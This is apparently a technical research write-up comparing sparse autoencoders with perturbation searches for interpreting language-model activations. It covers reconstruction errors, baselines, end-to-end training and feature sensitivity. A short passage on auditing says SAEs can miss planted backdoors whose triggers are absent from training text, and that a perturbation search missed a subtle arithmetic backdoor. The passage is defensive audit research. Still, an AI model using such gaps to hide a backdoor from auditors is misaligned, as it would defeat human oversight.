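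A monitor needs different tests, such as whether it still works on new kinds of text and when the concept is only as common as it would be in real use. In AxBench's balanced test, where half of the passages contained the concept, the linear probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B had an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. When only about 1% of passages contained the concept, the probe's score fell to 0.68.

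## Perturbation compared with sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which can find only properties that somebody has labelled, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and searches for influential perturbations need no labels, so both can find features that nobody thought to look for. But a standard SAE learns its directions from the activations alone, without running the rest of the model. Researchers have used perturbations to check whether the model responds to those directions, and the results depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

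### What an SAE learns from

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat x$. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, gives a typical form:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W_{d,i}\|$$

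Column $W_{d,i}$ of the decoder matrix is the dictionary direction of feature $i$. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second term penalises feature activity and drives most strengths to zero. This penalty includes the length of each dictionary direction because training could otherwise lower it by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

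The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. The table gives results for the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, using 131,072 dictionary directions. L0 is the average number of features active at once. In the last column, 100% means the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations.

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
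| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The SAE's training loss doesn't depend on what the later layers do with the activation. Suppose an activation contains feature A at strength 10 and feature B at strength 0.4, along perpendicular dictionary directions of length one, and the sparsity penalty has weight $\lambda = 1$. For a feature of true strength $a$, the recorded strength $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + f$ is $a - 0.5$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.5. The SAE therefore records A as 9.5 and drops B. If the later layers compute $0.1A + 20B$, the output falls from 9 to 0.95, even though the SAE has minimised its loss. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness in ordinary training, which tends to neglect features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output.

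An SAE can also find structure that the model never learned to use. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often get reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. The features of a random model can only reflect its architecture and the text it processes. A good score therefore isn't enough to show that a trained model uses the features the SAE finds.

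### Removing and doubling a feature

In April 2024, Jack Lindsey tested SAE features by perturbing them. He used a four-layer transformer and an SAE trained on the residual stream after the third layer. For each feature, he took text on which it was active, set its strength to zero or doubled it, and measured how much the model's loss rose. For comparison, he applied random perturbations of matching size.

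The features had more effect than isotropic noise. Anthropic acknowledge that such noise is arguably a weak baseline, since SAE directions probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter most. Lindsey also used stronger controls. He described the results as preliminary but generally supporting the view that SAE directions have an unusually large effect on the output.

Removing a feature moves the activation as far as doubling it does, in the opposite direction, yet removal did much more damage. Giglemiani and colleagues add that weakening a feature in Lindsey's experiments affected the output almost as much as removing it.

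The difference between removal and doubling may come from error correction, but it can also arise without it. If later layers round a feature to either on or off, doubling an active feature changes nothing, while removing it switches it off. For an example without rounding, suppose a linear model chooses between two tokens, and a feature adds 3 to the logit of the correct one. The loss is 0.05 with the feature and 0.69 without it. Doubling the feature lowers the loss to 0.002, because the model becomes more confident in the right answer. The KL divergence is also asymmetric, at 0.50 for removal and 0.10 for doubling. The distance between activations at a late layer would be a better test for rounding, because it avoids the softmax.

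### The damage from reconstruction errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whole reconstructions instead of single features. He replaced the residual stream activations of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered next-token predictions over two million tokens. He then repeated the test with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random vectors, depending on the layer, and he called the SAE errors pathological.

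Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. The sparsity penalty shrinks feature strengths, so reconstructions tend to be too short, but this didn't account for the gap. Compounding errors across many tokens didn't explain it either, because the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of the random vector when he replaced the activation at a single token. The reconstruction did far more harm than a typical random vector for some tokens and no more for others.

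This result could be evidence against SAEs, since they seem to lose something the model needs, but it could also be evidence in their favour. If the dictionary directions are close to the model's own features, an SAE error consists largely of a few features with the wrong strength. The theory of error correction predicts that the model will respond more to such a concentrated error than to noise spread over thousands of features.

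Lee and Heimersheim found that much of the gap came from the choice of baseline. They repeated the comparison using mixtures, which are differences between two vectors unrelated to the original activation. Isotropic noise again had much less effect than the SAE error, but mixtures of real activations or of covariance-matched random vectors generally had effects much closer to the SAE error's. At layer 6, the errors from SAEs with different L0 values all had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched mixture. At other layers, the SAE error was sometimes more harmful than this baseline and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim do not determine why.

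So the errors do affect the model, though they are not pathological, at least at layer 6. If the dictionary captured everything the model uses, the errors would have much less effect than a random perturbation along the axes where activations vary. The errors are also not random, even though their average effect is ordinary. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones, so enlarging the dictionary may not recover what is missing.

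### Sparser dictionaries and end-to-end training

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along single directions from an SAE's dictionary. For each text, they used the direction of a random feature that was inactive in that text but active elsewhere in the data. Whether these directions had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture depended on the kind of SAE and its L0. For every kind, directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect. They generally saw the same pattern for features that were already active.

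A stricter sparsity penalty may lead to directions that matter more to the model. But an SAE that can use only a few directions per activation also needs ones that account for a lot of variance. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that low-L0 directions may just be closer to the top principal components, which would make the model more sensitive to them without making them features. In Gemma-2-9B, principal components had an exponent near 2, like the random controls, while SAE directions averaged 2.28. Measuring the exponent separately for SAEs with different L0 values would help show whether the sparser ones represent better features or only directions with more variance.

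Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in 2024 to add the link to the model's output that standard SAE training lacks. During training, the rest of the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and the loss combines the sparsity penalty with the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the original one. A variant also penalises differences from the original activations at later layers, to discourage the model from reaching the same prediction through different computations.

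These SAEs didn't find more influential directions than ordinary SAEs, though one would expect them to. When Lee and Heimersheim compared SAEs with L0 values of about 30, the purely end-to-end directions had the least effect. The variant's directions had less effect than ordinary SAE directions for short pushes, but the difference shrank as the pushes grew longer. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 may not be entirely fair, because end-to-end SAEs then preserve more of the model's performance.

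Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this happens because end-to-end directions are more isotropic, meaning that they spread more evenly over activation space. As with isotropic noise, much of their length would then lie along axes where activations hardly vary. They suspect that training lowers the KL divergence by using parts of the space that real activations don't normally occupy. This fits with the observation that end-to-end reconstructions lie far from the original activations but lead to nearly the same predictions.

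The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Training penalises feature strength, so it should favour influential directions, which need only a short push to achieve their effect, over isotropic ones. The starting point of the test may explain the discrepancy. The training loss depends on the effect of a whole reconstruction, whereas Lee and Heimersheim add a single direction to a real activation. If end-to-end reconstructions lie in an unusual part of the space, their directions could have strong effects there and weak effects elsewhere. Pushing along the same directions from the reconstructions would test this.

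Lee and Heimersheim also extended each reconstruction error beyond its original length. For ordinary SAEs, the curves stayed close to the covariance-matched baseline. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The flat part is expected, since training selects for errors that don't affect the output. The steep rise suggests that these errors are harmless only up to a certain length, and that their directions can still affect the output.

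### Building activations from SAE features

If SAE features are the ingredients of real activations, one should be able to build a convincing activation from them. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this at an early layer of GPT-2 small. They encoded a real activation with an SAE, noted which features were active and how strongly, and replaced them with other features at the same strengths. They chose the replacements in three ways:

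- at random;
- from the features that are active about as often in ordinary text;
- to copy the angles between the strongest original feature and the others, with a new strongest feature that is also active about as often as the old one.

They then pushed real activations towards these artificial ones and recorded where the L2 distance at the final layer rose most steeply. The table gives this point first as a length and then as a percentage of the way to the target. The gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of these points and the corresponding one for real targets. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

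| Target of the push | Length at steepest rise | Gap | Percentage of the way | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Covariance-matched random vector | 26.2 | 0.44 | 65 | 0.62 |
| Random SAE features | 25.7 | 0.39 | 55 | 0.19 |
| Features matched by frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Features matched by frequency and angle | 21.7 | 0.11 | 56 | 0.22 |

Only the activations with matched angles come close to real ones when measured by length. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" (latents are features in the dictionary) and that the relations between its features matter.

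But much of this result comes from distance. The angle-matching recipe gives the new strongest feature a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with the old one, which places the artificial activation closer to the starting point, so a push of a given length covers a larger share of the distance between them. When the researchers measured position as a percentage of that distance, most of the advantage disappeared. They still write that random features did worse than the two matched kinds, but the random features have the smallest gap of the three. On this measure, all three kinds of artificial activation resemble real ones much more than covariance-matched vectors do. This supports building artificial activations from SAE features but provides little evidence about how the features have to be arranged.

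The arrangement mattered more in a second test, which used the artificial activations as starting points. All of them had less distinct plateaus than real activations. The plateaus were about as flat around activations with matched frequencies and angles as around covariance-matched random vectors, and they were steepest around activations with matched frequencies alone. According to the team's checks, the SAE's reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference.

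This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the error-correction theory. If later layers round every feature separately, an activation made of true features at realistic strengths should have a plateau whichever features it contains. Either the SAE features differ too much from the model's own, or the plateau depends on which features occur together. None of the recipes takes co-occurrence into account, so an artificial activation may combine features that never appear in the same text. Drawing the replacements from features that occur together would help distinguish these explanations.

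### A large catalogue or a few strong directions

SAEs need far more data than perturbation searches. Anthropic suggests 200,000 training steps with at least 2,048 activations each as a reasonable default, which comes to more than 400 million activations. Gurnee tested SAEs with 24,576 dictionary directions per layer, trained on 300 million tokens. MELBO and deep causal transcoding can learn their vectors from a single prompt.

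Training an SAE takes extra data, but the SAE can then describe every activation. It can list the active features of any new text with little computation, whether or not they affect the output much. A search produces a set of interventions. A researcher can measure how strongly a new activation points along a vector from the search, but the vectors together don't describe that activation.

However, an SAE's dictionary depends on its training data. The loss is an average over all activations, so a feature that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to it. If the training text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, devoting a direction to the backdoor doesn't reduce the loss. Mack and Turner's search found two planted backdoors without their triggers because it could push activations to values that ordinary text doesn't produce.

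The search has the opposite weakness, since it rewards large changes and missed the subtler backdoor that swapped addition and multiplication. An SAE might separate such a feature if the swap happened often enough in its data, though the feature could also be too weak to survive the sparsity penalty. In an audit, SAEs are therefore most useful for an overview of what a model represents on familiar text, and perturbation is most useful for finding behaviour that familiar text doesn't bring out.

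Even on familiar text, a dictionary is not a unique or complete list of the model's directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries that differ only in the random seed used for training. With limited computing power, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions in different dictionaries are hardly more alike than chance. If two training runs describe the same activations equally well with different directions, at least one set probably isn't the one the model uses. Perturbation could help choose between the sets, but perturbation searches from different random starting points also find different vectors.

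### Another meaning of sensitivity

Research on SAEs also uses the word "sensitivity", but with a different meaning. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines the sensitivity of a feature as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it most. In a perturbation experiment, the sensitivity of a direction describes how the model's output responds to a push along it.

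Sensitivity in the SAE sense can differ completely from sensitivity to perturbation. A feature that is active on every mention of watermelons has perfect sensitivity in the SAE sense, even if the model never uses its direction. Perturbing a dormant pathway, one that no text activates, may have a strong effect on the output.

To measure feature sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collect 15 pieces of text that activate a feature and have GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. They don't write a description of the feature first, because an inaccurate description could produce the wrong texts and make a good feature look unreliable.

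In a test of an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, most of the features that passed the filters scored well. But of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the texts generated to imitate their real examples, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Poor imitations therefore can't explain many of the failures.

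A known cause of such failures is feature absorption. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, the sparsity penalty favors representing a text about algebra with the algebra feature alone. The mathematics feature then doesn't activate, even though algebra is part of mathematics. Average sensitivity also fell as the SAEs grew wider, so a larger dictionary can be less reliable. The filters excluded 79% of the features in million-feature SAEs and 51% in the smallest SAEs of the same family, so the comparison covers only a minority of the features in the widest SAEs.

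Feature absorption also affects perturbation experiments. Lee and Heimersheim pushed along features that were inactive in the text, but if a feature often fails to respond to its own concept, the concept may be present even when the feature is inactive. The push would then strengthen the concept instead of introducing it, which could have much less effect, for the same reason that doubling an active feature has less effect than removing it.

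### Training SAEs with information about the output

End-to-end SAEs run the rest of the model during training. A less expensive approach is to use gradients. Anthropic proposed adding two terms to the SAE loss, based on the gradient of the language model's loss $L$:

$$\alpha \sum_i \left| f_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} \right| \; + \; \beta\, \big| (x - \hat x) \cdot \nabla_x L \big|$$

Multiplying a feature's strength by its gradient gives an estimate of how much the feature contributes to the model's loss. The first term of the training objective favours explanations in which only a few features contribute, and the second penalises reconstruction errors that are likely to change the loss.

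In the earlier example, if we take the gradient of the output instead of the loss, feature A contributes $10 \cdot 0.1 = 1$ and feature B contributes $0.4 \cdot 20 = 8$, although A is 25 times as strong. The reconstruction error is 0.5 along A and 0.4 along B, so its estimated effect on the output is $0.05 + 8 = 8.05$, which is exactly how much the output fell. Penalizing this effect when training the SAE favors keeping B.

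In a one-layer transformer, the features from this loss seemed about as good as ordinary ones at first glance, but the team did not consider the test conclusive. Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAEs similarly use gradients as well as activations to learn the dictionary. Both methods share a weakness of derivatives, which can be small on a plateau even for features the model uses.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues instead used the Jacobian before training the SAE. They averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B to the last layer, kept the 1,536 most sensitive of its 2,304 singular directions, and removed the others from each activation. They then trained an SAE of a new design on what was left. This SAE applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, then uses the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it.

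Deleting the less sensitive third made probes limited to a few coordinates more accurate on 36 classification tasks. With an SAE, though, most of the improvement over existing designs came from the new SAE design, and filtering the activations gave a consistent further gain only in some settings. On a broader set of 113 tasks, the new SAEs were only marginally better than the existing ones.

The deleted directions still mattered to the model. In the main comparisons, using the filtered activations without any SAE recovered 92–95% of the loss, while reconstructions from an SAE trained on the full activations recovered 97–99%. Deleting the third of the dimensions expected to have little effect therefore hurt the loss more than that SAE's reconstruction errors did. Derivatives predict the effects of small perturbations, and deleting a third of the dimensions can be a large perturbation. The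 deletion may also remove a constant part of the activations that later layers rely on. Subtracting the mean first could test this.

These benchmarks test whether a probe can read information from the features, so they don't show that the model responds more strongly to the new directions. Perturbing the activations along those directions would test that, but the baseline would need the same Jacobian filtering. Otherwise the new directions could have a larger effect merely because the filtering had removed the part of the space to which the model is least sensitive.
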